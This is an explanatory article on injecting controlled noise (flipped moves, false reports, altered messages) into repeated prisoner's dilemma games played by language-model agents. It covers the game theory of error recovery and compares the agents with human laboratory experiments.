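# Designs for injecting controlled noise into repeated games played by language-model agents

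## Repeated games and the points at which an error can enter

In a repeated game, the same players play a game many times and learn after each round what happened in it. Economists and biologists have long used such games to study how cooperation starts and breaks down, and researchers now also have large language models play them. Cooperation between real parties can fail by intent or by accident, such as when a payment goes astray or one side misreads what the other did. To see how language-model agents cope with accidents, researchers deliberately add errors, called noise, at a rate they control. Noise can alter the action an agent takes, the report of what happened, or the messages that agents exchange, and which of these it alters determines what an experiment can show about recovery from errors.

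### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The usual game is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The most common payoffs are those of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 for the player, 3 for the partner | 0 for the player, 5 for the partner |
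| **Player defects** | 5 for the player, 0 for the partner | 1 for the player, 1 for the partner |

Defecting earns a player more points in a round whatever the partner does (5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects). Two players who meet once and care only about their own points therefore both defect, and get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other would average 2.5 points per player per round, so steady cooperation is the best a pair can do. The four outcomes also give a player four different scores, so a player who knows its own move and its points can work out what the partner did, which becomes important once reports can be false.

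Repetition gives players a reason to cooperate, because those who defect now can lose the cooperation of others later. The reason weakens if everyone knows which round is the last. A defection in that round can't be punished later, so players expect it and may as well defect in the round before, and so on back to the start. Many experimenters therefore let chance end the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the standard device, a fixed probability that the game continues after each round. If that probability is δ, a game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. Some papers give the stopping probability instead. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) call it w, so their w = 0.01 is a continuation probability of 0.99, or a hundred rounds on average.

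If the partner cooperates until it meets a defection and then defects for good, cooperating throughout does at least as well as defecting when the continuation probability δ is 1/2 or more. Cooperating throughout earns an expected 3/(1 − δ) points. Defecting earns 5 points now and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Six strategies appear often in this literature. All are memory-one strategies, meaning that the probability of cooperating depends only on the outcome of the previous round. In the table, the player's own last move comes first, so CD means that the player cooperated and the partner defected.

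| Strategy | First move | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | C | 1 | q | 1 | q |
| Grim trigger | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move. Generous tit-for-tat does the same, except that it cooperates after a defection with probability q. In 1985, Per Molander calculated how large q can be before stingier strategies profit from it. At these payoffs his formula gives 1/3, the smaller of 1/3 and 1/2. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 25%, which does not follow from the formula it quotes.) Win-stay lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, repeats its move after scoring 5 or 3 and changes it after scoring 1 or 0.

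Grim trigger, as defined in words, cooperates until its partner defects and then never cooperates again. The memory-one version in the table plays identically when there is no noise, but it also reacts to its own defections, so a single accidental one is enough to keep it defecting.

### How a language model plays

A language model that a program calls afresh each round has no memory of earlier rounds, so its only information about the game is the text of the prompt. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) turned the payoff table into written rules and sent them to the model with the history so far and a question asking for a move. The model answered with one token (a word or part of a word), either F or J. These letters stood for the two moves and avoided the moral connotations of "cooperate" and "defect". The program then added both players'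 moves and scores to the history and sent the longer prompt for the next round. Each game lasted ten rounds.

Later prompts vary the details. In the full games of Pal and colleagues, the moves are L and R, and the history lists both choices and both scores for every round. The prompt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) names the moves outright and asks for an answer in JSON, a structured text format, with one field for reasoning and another for the choice. A program then has to read the move from that text. If it misreads the answer, it changes a move without anyone planning it, so the raw text is worth keeping. The layout of the history may matter too. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) tests this by giving models the record of a ten-round game as either a table or a narrative.

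In another design, the model does not play the rounds itself. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies in advance, converted these into Python programs, and had the programs play matches of 1,000 rounds. Noise in such a match alters the program's moves, so the results are evidence of how well the model planned for errors, but not of how it would react to one during a game.

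### One round, stage by stage

When the model does play round by round, each round between two agents, A and B, passes through the same stages:

1. **Intended action.** Each model answers its prompt, and the program parses the answer into C or D.
2. **Realised action.** This is the move that counts. It equals the intended action unless an *action flip* replaces it with the other one.
3. **Payoff.** The program looks up the two realised actions in the payoff table.
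4. **Reported action.** The program states to each agent what was played. A *corrupted report* misstates it here.
5. **Message.** If the game allows talk, each agent sends the other some text. A *perturbed message* is one that the program drops, alters or replaces on the way. Some designs put this stage before the move.
6. **Next prompt.** The program adds the report, the points and any message to the history, and the next round begins.

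Action flips are the oldest of the three types. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) treated noise as random errors in implementing a choice. Willis and colleagues gave each player's move an independent 10% chance of being switched to the other move in every round. With a noise rate of ε, both moves survive with probability (1 − ε)² and both flip with probability ε². At 10%, neither move flips in 81% of rounds, one flips in 18%, and both flip in 1%.

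When noise flips an agent's move from cooperation to defection, its partner cannot tell whether the defection was intended. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026), which studies inference programs rather than language models, works out when an error is the more likely explanation. The observer must have been more than 1 − ε sure beforehand that the other player intended to cooperate, where ε is the noise rate. That means over 90% sure with 10% noise and over 99% sure with 1% noise, because the rarer errors are, the less likely it is that one caused the defection.

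The experimenter must separately decide which action to show the agent whose move was flipped. In a language-model prompt, a history line that begins "you chose" must contain either the intended or the realised action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Robert Sugden on players who know of their own slips while their opponents do not, and who can atone by cooperating more afterwards.

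*Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors* (2019) provides a formal model of corrupted reports. Instead of seeing the other player's action, each player gets a private signal of it that may be wrong, and the player's payoff depends only on its own action and that signal. It is easy to break this payoff assumption by accident in a prompt. If the history lists a defection by the partner but 3 points for the agent, the agent can deduce that the report is false. An experimenter who wants the agent to believe the report must also falsify the points or leave them out.

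An error can enter through the messages between agents without directly changing their moves or the record of those moves. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), for instance, replaces one model's messages to another with random decimal or hexadecimal sequences in repeated games.

The three types differ in how they can lower scores. Noise has a mechanical effect if it lowers scores by changing moves, even when no agent chooses differently because of it. It has a behavioural effect if agents choose differently because of it, whether their scores rise or fall.

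| Noise | What it changes | What it leaves alone | Mechanical effect | Behavioural effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action flip | Realised action, and with it the points and normally the report | Intended action in that round | Yes | Possible |
| Corrupted report | What an agent reads about a move | Both agents' actual moves in that round | None | Possible |
| Perturbed message | What an agent reads from its partner | Moves and reports in that round | None | Possible |

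### Two tit-for-tat players and one slip

*Include noise*, a documentation page for Axelrod, a Python library for simulating repeated games, gives the realised moves below for ten rounds between two tit-for-tat players. The intended moves follow from the tit-for-tat rule, and the points from the payoff table.

| Round | A intends | A's realised move | B intends | B's realised move | Points (A, B) |
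|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | C | C | C | C | 3, 3 each round |
| 4 | C | **D** | C | C | 5, 0 |
| 5 | C | C | D | D | 0, 5 |
| 6 | D | D | C | C | 5, 0 |
| 7 | C | C | D | D | 0, 5 |
| 8 | D | D | C | **D** | 1, 1 |
| 9–10 | D | D | D | D | 1, 1 each round |

Noise flips A's move in round 4. In round 5 B copies that defection, while A copies B's earlier cooperation and plays C. In round 6 the roles are reversed, and the two would keep alternating until another error. In round 8 noise flips B's cooperation, so both players defect and then keep copying each other's defection. If it had flipped A's defection instead, both would have cooperated from round 8 until the next error. Over a very long game such errors lower the average to 2.25 points per round, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, which is what two players choosing at random would get.

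Each player ends with 22 points, against 30 in a game without noise. If both players had ignored the two flips and kept intending to cooperate, each would have scored 5 once, 0 once and 3 in the other eight rounds, for a total of 29. The flips alone therefore account for one point of each player's eight-point loss, and retaliation accounts for the other seven.

If the error in round 4 is instead a corrupted report, A cooperates and both players get 3 points, but B reads that A defected. B retaliates in round 5, and the same alternation begins. Tit-for-tat plays the same way after either error, but a language model may not, because A's history can differ. An action flip can leave the defection that provoked B in that history, while a corrupted report leaves unbroken cooperation followed by an unexplained defection. A perturbed message would not have affected this pair, because tit-for-tat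 ignores messages.

### Why researchers add noise, and what they must record

Without noise, many pairs of models never defect, so they have nothing to recover from. When Willis and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write cooperative strategies, those strategies cooperated with one another at a rate that rounded to 100%. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma when it answered without written reasoning, whether it saw no history or the last 80 rounds. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen cooperated in every round and Gemma and Falcon in more than 87%, while humans with a fixed partner cooperated in 56.1%.

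A record of unbroken cooperation shows only what a player does after mutual cooperation (CC), which is one column of the strategy table. Always cooperate, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and every other strategy in the table except always defect have the same entry in that column, so the record fits both a player that would ignore any defection and one that would never cooperate again after one. It contains no evidence of leniency (not retaliating after a defection) or forgiveness (returning to cooperation after retaliating). Behavior after a defection can be very different. The models that Pal and colleagues tested cooperated throughout their open-ended games, but four of the five always defected when a prompt told them that the partner had just exploited them.

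Some models defect without injected noise, such as Phi, which cooperated in only 28% of rounds with a fixed partner in the comparison with humans. But when a model chooses to defect, whatever in the earlier rounds led to that choice may also affect later play. A random flip is unrelated to earlier rounds, so the experimenter can attribute the response to the defection itself. Results from noise-free games also cannot replace the missing results from noisy ones. When *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) added noise to simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, aggressive outcomes became more common for all twelve combinations of model and prompt.

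To separate a slip from the response to it, an experiment has to log each agent's intended, realised and reported actions in every round. Standard software does not necessarily do so. An example in the Axelrod library's *Creating Matches* pairs a player that always cooperates with one that alternates, at a noise rate of 0.2. The printed record shows the first player defecting in two of five rounds. A reader can identify these flips only because the player's rule is known, and a language model has no known rule. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that models' moves depart from the nearest textbook strategy in 7% to 21% of rounds without injected noise. Some of those departures may belong to strategies outside the textbook list, but they would look the same as flips in a log that contains only realised moves.

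*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) measured intended and realised actions separately and found a wide gap between them. The game was a stag hunt, in which a group succeeds only if enough members choose the cooperative option, here three out of five. The program inverted every move of certain agents, both in the public record and in the payoffs, and had the model write a new justification to match, so the design combined action flips with altered messages. With four of the five agents inverted, groups succeeded in 12% of rounds by their realised actions and in 78% by their intended ones. The 12% figure alone would suggest that the models had largely stopped trying to cooperate. The 78% figure does not measure play without noise either, because agents chose their later moves after reading the inverted ones. With one agent inverted, the success rate by intended actions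 was 97%.

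## What theory predicts for each type of error

Theorists calculate the average effect of noise by treating a repeated game as a Markov chain, a process in which the chances for the next step depend only on the current state. For memory-one strategies, the state is the outcome of the last round. The calculation gives the number of points each strategy should lose at a given noise rate, and experimenters can compare a language model's play with that prediction.

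### From a strategy to a Markov chain

Suppose that a strategy cooperates with probability p after some outcome. With action flips at a noise rate of ε, an intended cooperation survives with probability 1 − ε, and an intended defection turns into cooperation with probability ε. The player therefore ends up cooperating with probability

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

A cooperation probability of 1 becomes 1 − ε, and a probability of 0 becomes ε. Tit-for-tat, listed in the strategy table as 1, 0, 1, 0, becomes 1 − ε, ε, 1 − ε, ε.

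Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, combine two such players by multiplying their probabilities. If A cooperates with probability a after a given outcome and B with probability b, the next round is CC with probability ab, CD with a(1 − b), DC with (1 − a)b and DD with (1 − a)(1 − b). A's CD is B's DC, so the two players look up different entries in their strategies. For two tit-for-tat players, with A's move written first, this gives:

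| Last round | Next: CC | Next: CD | Next: DC | Next: DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | (1 − ε)² | ε(1 − ε) | ε(1 − ε) | ε² |
| CD | ε(1 − ε) | ε² | (1 − ε)² | ε(1 − ε) |
| DC | ε(1 − ε) | (1 − ε)² | ε² | ε(1 − ε) |
| DD | ε² | ε(1 − ε) | ε(1 − ε) | (1 − ε)² |

Every column adds up to 1, so if each outcome has a probability of 1/4 in one round, it also has a probability of 1/4 in the next. When ε is between 0 and 1, no entry is zero, so this is the only steady distribution, and the game approaches it whatever the first moves were. In the long run, two tit-for-tat players therefore spend a quarter of their rounds in each outcome and average (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points, the figure mentioned earlier. This average is the same whether ε is 10% or one in a million.

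*The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) had already shown that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels. Making errors rarer does not help because tit-for-tat needs a second error to end the feud started by the first. Halving the error rate ε therefore halves both the rate at which feuds begin and the rate at which they end.

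However, a short game may end long before it reaches the steady distribution. The expected score in round t is 2.25 + x − x²/4, where x = (1 − 2ε)^t. With 1% noise, two tit-for-tat players average 2.94 points per round over ten rounds and 2.62 over a hundred. With 10% noise, the averages are 2.56 and 2.29. Scores close to 3 in a ten-round game with 1% noise therefore don't show that the agents are more forgiving than tit-for-tat.

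The same matrix works for any pair of memory-one strategies. An experimenter can estimate a language model's four probabilities, for example from its answers to invented histories, and enter them in the matrix to predict the model's long-run score under noise. The prediction is reliable only to the extent that the model's choices depend on the previous round alone.

### How other strategies recover from a flip

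Two players using win-stay lose-shift can recover from a flip without a second one. Suppose noise turns A's cooperation into a defection. A scores 5 and stays with defection, while B scores 0 and shifts to defection. In the next round both defect and score 1, so both shift back to cooperation two rounds after the flip.

In *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas*, Zhang, Wu and Wang (2024) derived how often such players cooperate in the long run. They studied a family of strategies that cooperate only if all players made the same move as one another in each of the last K rounds. With two players and K = 1, this is win-stay lose-shift, and the cooperation rate is

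ε + (1 − 2ε)[(1 − ε)² + ε²]

The bracketed term is the probability that the two players' realised moves matched in the last round, either because neither move flipped or because both did. Two win-stay lose-shift players always intend the same move, so nothing else in the history affects what they intend next. The formula gives 97% cooperation at 1% noise, 86% at 5% and 76% at 10%.

The table below applies the chain to all six strategies. It shows the long-run points per round when both players use the same one.

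| Strategy of both players | ε = 1% | ε = 5% | ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2.99 | 2.95 | 2.89 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (q = 1/3) | 2.97 | 2.86 | 2.74 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2.95 | 2.78 | 2.60 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Grim trigger (memory-one) | 1.04 | 1.19 | 1.37 |
| Always defect | 1.03 | 1.15 | 1.29 |

Players who always cooperate don't react to the other player's moves, so their loss comes only from the flipped moves themselves and is 0.11 points per round at 10% noise. Tit-for-tat loses 0.75 points per round at the same noise rate, nearly all of it from retaliation. Grim trigger and always defect score better with more noise because flips turn some of their defections into cooperation. A rise in scores after adding noise therefore doesn't prove that agents have become more cooperative.

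A strategy that does well against itself may still do badly against others. A partner that always defects against win-stay lose-shift alternately gets 5 points and 1 point, an average of 3, as much as it would get by cooperating. Wu and Axelrod compared three remedies for action flips in tournaments and simulated populations. Win-stay lose-shift was not robust. Generous tit-for-tat did very well against players that had not adapted to noise. Against players that had, a contrite version of tit-for-tat, described below, restored cooperation even more effectively and without the risk of exploitation.

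Much of tit-for-tat's fame comes from tournaments without injected noise. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the surviving 1980s code and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs, and an entry by Otto Borufsen won another 31%. Borufsen's entry plays much like tit-for-tat but has extra rules for escaping alternating defections. Several lesser-known entries performed strongly when the researchers added noise.

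These predictions also assume that both players move at once, so they no longer apply if a program lets the second agent see the first agent's move before choosing. In *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) had players take turns, with a 5% error rate and 100 moves each. Full cooperation without errors would have scored 200 points. Win-stay lose-shift and tit-for-tat scored 106.5 and 104.5 against themselves, because neither strategy corrects errors when moves alternate. Forgiver, which defects once after a defection and then cooperates whatever the partner does, recovered from errors within three rounds and scored 174.8 against itself.

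### Why a false report needs a different repair

As the ten-round example showed, tit-for-tat plays the same way after a false report as after an action flip. Apart from the first round, its transition table is the same whether reports are corrupted or actions are flipped at rate ε, and it scores 2.25 points in both cases. Other strategies react differently to the two types of error, and contrite tit-for-tat is the clearest example of why.

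Contrite tit-for-tat, which Boerlijst and colleagues trace to Robert Sugden, assigns each player a good or bad standing. A player who cooperates is in good standing. A player who defects falls into bad standing unless it was in good standing and its partner was not, in which case the defection counts as justified punishment. A player using the strategy defects only in that case. If it defects by accident, it therefore accepts one round of punishment without retaliating.

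Suppose both players use this strategy. In the first game below, noise flips A's move in round 1. In the second, both cooperate in round 1, but B reads that A defected.

| Round | Action flip: A, B | Corrupted report: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **D**, C | C, C (B reads D, C) |
| 2 | C, D | C, D |
| 3 | C, C | D, C |
| 4 | C, C | C, D |
| 5 | C, C | D, C |

After the flip, both players know that A is in bad standing. B punishes A in round 2, A cooperates, and mutual cooperation resumes. After the false report, only B believes that A is in bad standing. B's defection in round 2 looks justified to B but unprovoked to A, so A punishes it in round 3. B regards that as a fresh offence, and the two take turns defecting until another error occurs. Both follow the rules of contrition correctly, but they disagree about who is in bad standing.

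The same thing happens after an action flip if A never learns of it, because A believes that it cooperated and treats B's punishment as unprovoked. Contrition thus depends on whether agents see their own flips, which the experimenter decides. In *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, Yi, Baek and Choi (2016) searched all 65,536 deterministic strategies with a two-round memory for ones that recover from flips, exploit unconditional cooperators and can't be exploited repeatedly. The strategy they selected plays tit-for-tat until it recognises its own error, and then does the opposite of its partner's last move until cooperation resumes or the partner has defected alone twice in a row. This alternative to contrition needs no standing, but it similarly assumes that both players see the true history of moves.

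Win-stay lose-shift recovers from a false report. If B misreads A's cooperation as defection, B shifts to defection in the next round and scores 5 against A's 0. B then stays with defection and A shifts to it, so both defect once. Mutual defection sends both players back to cooperation, even if they disagree about who was at fault. Recovery takes three rounds, instead of the two needed after a mistaken move.

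The next table shows how many points the two players lose in total after an isolated error, compared with unbroken cooperation. It assumes that players see their own flips.

| Strategy of both players | One action flip | One corrupted report |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 0 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2 | 1 per round until another error |
| Generous tit-for-tat (q = 1/3) | 3 on average | 2 on average |
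| Win-stay lose-shift | 5 | 5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 per round until another error | 1 per round until another error |

Among strategies that retaliate, contrite tit-for-tat loses the least when recovering from a flip, but it cannot recover from a false report. An agent's success with one kind of noise is therefore weak evidence of how it will do with the other. Boerlijst and colleagues ran 100 simulations of evolving populations in which only flips occurred. Each population began with nothing but defectors, and defecting against a cooperator earned 5.5 points instead of 5. Contrite tit-for-tat or mixtures of close relatives took over in 79 of the simulations. They conclude that contrite tit-for-tat cannot persist once players also misperceive moves.

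They also describe a strategy, Prudent Pavlov, that withstands both types of error. It usually plays like win-stay lose-shift but returns to cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. It labels its own defections and ignores its partner's standing, so the players have nothing to disagree about. However, the pair takes longer to resume cooperation, so at the standard payoffs they lose 9 points between them after one error of either kind.

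### How much an observed defection should count

The strategies above apply a fixed rule to every defection. A player could instead ask how likely it is that the defection was an accident. Let p be the probability, before the move, that the partner intends to cooperate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it intended to cooperate after all, given that it was seen to defect, is

εp / [εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p)]

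The numerator is the probability that the partner intended to cooperate and the action flipped. The second term of the denominator is the probability that the partner intended to defect and the action did not flip. The table uses p = 0.95 and also shows the result after a second consecutive defection, assuming that the partner's intention stays the same in both rounds.

| Noise rate | Cooperative intent after one defection | After two in a row |
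|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 12.5% | 0.73 | 0.28 |

A player who is 95% sure that its partner intends to cooperate should consider a defection equally likely to be accidental or deliberate at 5% noise, and probably deliberate at 1%. An agent that retaliates at 1% noise may therefore be reasoning correctly, but the same retaliation would be harder to defend at 12.5%. Even if the defection was deliberate, the player may gain by forgiving it and restoring cooperation.

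The formula also applies to corrupted reports if ε is the chance that a report is false, but the conclusion is then that the partner actually cooperated. The partner doesn't know that its move was misreported, so any retaliation will look unprovoked.

Perturbed messages cannot affect strategies that ignore them, but in the Bayesian calculation a message can matter by changing p. Suppose a believable promise raises p from 0.95 to 0.99. At 5% noise, this raises the probability that a later defection was an accident from 0.50 to 0.84. If noise destroys the promise, the effect may not appear until the next defection, which the agent will then judge more harshly. An experiment with perturbed messages but no defections could miss this effect.

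### When both players infer intentions

Mahadew and Shock built agents that reason about intentions in this way and gave them the true noise rate. These agents are not language models. Each agent treats the two intended actions as a hidden state and the two realised actions as noisy evidence of it. It starts without knowing how its partner reacts to events, and learns this by counting which intentions seem to follow which. It chooses moves by active inference, a method from theoretical neuroscience that scores each action by its expected payoff and the information it would yield.

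The experiment compared these agents with a version that treats every realised action as intended. It covered six noise rates from 0 to 25%, with 30 random seeds and 5,000 rounds per game. Each agent played against a copy of itself, against tit-for-tat and against win-stay lose-shift.

Against a copy of itself, the intention-reading agent cooperated almost perfectly without noise and did better than the simpler agent at 5% noise. Between 10% and 15%, its cooperation collapsed and its score fell below that of the simpler agent, which had declined gradually. Forgiving a single defection again requires p to exceed 1 − ε. The table compares this threshold with the value of p that the agents had learned by round 500 for the state of mutual cooperation.

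| Noise rate | Learned p | p needed to forgive | Rounds of mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.954 | 0.95 | 80% |
| 10% | 0.907 | 0.90 | 60% |
| 15% | 0.761 | 0.85 | 25% |

More noise lowers the threshold, but it also causes more retaliation, which lowers p. At 15% noise, p has fallen further than the threshold. From then on, an agent that retaliates intends to defect. Its partner correctly infers this and retaliates too, and both learn to expect less cooperation.

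The agents actually planned five rounds ahead, so Mahadew and Shock extended the condition to a window of h rounds. An agent should blame noise for at most k defections in the window, where k is the following number, rounded down:

½ [ h + ln(p^h / (1 − p^h)) / ln((1 − ε)/ε) ]

With h = 5, this gives two defections at all three noise rates, so the agents' ability to tell accidents from hostility did not deteriorate. But the probability that a partner would intend to cooperate for five rounds in a row (p⁵) fell from 0.79 to 0.61 to 0.26. These values are very close to the observed cooperation rates, although Mahadew and Shock caution that three data points can't establish the relationship.

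The collapse between 10% and 15% noise depends on how often agents revise their model of the partner and on what they expect at the start. In shorter tuning runs at 5% noise, agents that revised their model every 50 rounds cooperated mutually in 82% of rounds, while otherwise identical agents that revised it every five rounds did so in 16%. At 15% noise, agents that initially expected reciprocity maintained 71% mutual cooperation, compared with 26% for those with neutral expectations. Language models also start a game with expectations, but an experimenter can't set them as precisely.

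Cooperation did not collapse in this way against tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat has no beliefs for noise to damage. Mahadew and Shock report that the intention-reading agent had a consistent advantage, which disappeared at 25% noise. The advantage may be small in points, since in the tuning runs the settings they chose for the two agents scored within 0.04 points per round of each other at every noise rate up to 25%. Against win-stay lose-shift, both agents learned to defect continually as soon as there was any noise. Mutual cooperation collapsed while their scores stayed high, so neither measure alone would have shown what was happening.

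The comparison also gives the intention-reading agent two advantages that the simpler agent lacks, a concept of intention and knowledge of the true noise rate. Mahadew and Shock argue that the concept matters more, because an agent without it has no use for the rate. They leave to future work a comparison with a simpler agent that takes the known rate into account.

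## Human experiments with noisy repeated games

Theory predicts how fixed strategies fare after errors, but people choose their own strategies. Economists have added noise to repeated games in the laboratory to learn which ones they choose. Several of these experiments share a basic design and change one element, such as whether players can see each other's intentions, so comparing them helps explain why noise harms cooperation. Researchers also compare language models with the human players in these experiments.

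### The standard design

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) used 384 participants at Harvard and became the model for later experiments. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the treatment, so the ratio of benefit to cost was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4. Defecting cost nothing and gave nothing. At a ratio of 4, two cooperators earned 6 units each and two defectors earned nothing, while a lone defector earned 8 and its partner lost 2. Defecting therefore gained a player 2 units whatever the partner did, whereas in Axelrod's tournament it gained 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

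After each round the game continued with probability 7/8, so it lasted eight rounds on average. When a game ended, each player met a new partner, in an order that prevented anyone's choices from affecting the partners they met later. The noise flipped each action with probability 1/8 at all four ratios. Two more groups played at a ratio of 4, one with a flip probability of 1/16 and the other with no noise.

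Fudenberg and colleagues labelled the moves A and B in their instructions, which stated the continuation probability and the noise rate. The instructions also included a worked example giving the probability that noise would flip neither move, one move or both. After each round, both players saw the two realised actions, so they could tell when noise had flipped their own move, but they never learned what their partner had intended. Everyone took a short quiz on the rules and played a practice round before the paid games.

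In a departure from the instructions, the researchers drew the game lengths in advance, and the sequence happened to contain unusually few short games. They found no sign that players noticed and adjusted.

### Leniency and forgiveness

In a questionnaire after the games, many players wrote that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt after a first defection and had defected only after two or three. Fudenberg and colleagues called this leniency and distinguished it from forgiveness, the willingness to cooperate again after punishing. Tit-for-tat is forgiving but not lenient, while a version of grim trigger that waits for three bad rounds before defecting forever is lenient but not forgiving.

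To measure leniency, the researchers took cases in which both players had cooperated until one defected in the previous round, and counted how often the other player still cooperated. To measure forgiveness, they took players who had started by cooperating, had then cooperated in a round when the other player defected, and had themselves defected in the previous round. They counted how often these players cooperated again. The results below come from the last four games of each session, when players had some experience.

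| Benefit-cost ratio | Noise rate | Participants | Cooperation, first round | Cooperation, all rounds | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 72 | 54% | 32% | 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 52 | 75% | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 64 | 79% | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 90 | 76% | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 58 | 87% | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | 0 | 48 | 83% | 78% | 42% | 19% |

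(The paper's text gives 17% for leniency at a ratio of 1.5, but its table and a 2015 follow-up both give 29%.)

The largest change comes between ratios of 1.5 and 2, where leniency more than doubles. At 1.5, the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone) is for both players to always defect. From 2 upwards, there are also equilibria in which players start by cooperating, so people were lenient mainly where leniency could benefit them.

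Noise at a rate of 1/16 did not reduce cooperation, while noise at 1/8 reduced it by 19 percentage points. Players were more lenient at either noise rate than without noise, as expected if they allow for accidents, but somewhat less lenient at 1/8 than at 1/16. Fudenberg and colleagues call this difference surprising. The Bayesian formula given earlier implies that a player equally sure of its partner at both rates should think an accident more likely at 1/8. Players at 1/8 may have been less sure of their partners from the start, because uncooperative strategies were about twice as common there (23% against 11%).

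### Estimating which strategies people use

To estimate how many players used each strategy, the researchers applied a method that Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced in 2011. It starts from a list of candidate strategies and assumes that each player follows one of them throughout, but departs from it with a fixed probability μ at each choice. If a player made n choices and a strategy s correctly predicts m of them, the likelihood that s produced those choices is

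(1 − μ)^m μ^(n − m)

The method multiplies this likelihood by the strategy's share of the population, p(s), and adds up the results for all the candidates. That gives the likelihood of one player's record. A computer then looks for the shares and the value of μ that maximise the sum over players of

ln Σₛ p(s) (1 − μ)^m μ^(n − m)

Suppose that a player made 32 choices, about as many as in four games, and that μ is 9%. If tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, predicts 29 of the choices and tit-for-tat predicts 24, the choices are (0.91/0.09)⁵, or about 100,000, times as likely under tit-for-two-tats as under tit-for-tat. A few rounds in which similar strategies predict different choices can therefore distinguish them, but only if defections occur.

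The researchers compared predictions with intended actions, so a flip did not count as a departure from the player's strategy. They tested the method on simulated players and closely recovered each strategy's true share, although the method may miss strategies that fewer than 5% of players use. The result depends on the list of candidate strategies. Generous tit-for-tat, which cooperates at random after some defections, shows up as tit-for-three-tats if the list contains no random strategies. This misidentification is a risk with language models whose answers are sampled at random. When Fudenberg and colleagues added random strategies, they still attributed most of the leniency to longer memory.

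They began with 20 candidate strategies and kept the 11 that a significant share of players used in at least one payoff treatment. The next table gives the estimated shares of some of these strategies, and of win-stay lose-shift, at 1/8 noise. It also gives how many units each strategy would earn per game against the estimated mix of players.

| Strategy | Share, ratio 1.5 | Units per game | Share, ratio 4 | Units per game |
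|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 29% | 3.73 | 23% | 21.04 |
| Tit-for-tat | 19% | 2.40 | 7% | 29.01 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 5% | 1.53 | 20% | 29.67 |
| Two defections after two defections in a row | 0% | 1.86 | 12% | 29.62 |
| Grim trigger | 14% | 3.02 | 4% | 23.99 |
| Grim trigger after three bad rounds | 6% | 1.79 | 11% | 29.23 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 0% | 0.72 | 0% | 25.36 |

At 1/8 noise, lenient strategies made up 18% of the population at a ratio of 1.5 and between 60% and 63% at the higher ratios. Forgiving strategies, which overlap with lenient ones, rose from 31% at the lowest ratio to 57% at the highest. At a ratio of 4, lenient strategies made up 40% of the population without noise and 82% with 1/16 noise. More than half of that 40% were players classified as always cooperating, some of whom may never have encountered a defection.

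Tit-for-two-tats earned 41% more than always defecting at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 4, yet almost a quarter of players always defected. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that noise makes it hard to learn what cooperation would earn, and some players hardly ever tried it. Tit-for-tat earned within 3% of the best strategy in use, perhaps because a game of eight rounds leaves little time for long runs of retaliation. The data therefore support starting with cooperation more strongly than they support leniency after a first defection. No players appeared to use win-stay lose-shift in the four payoff treatments, although it is an equilibrium at a ratio of 4 and is prominent in evolutionary theory.

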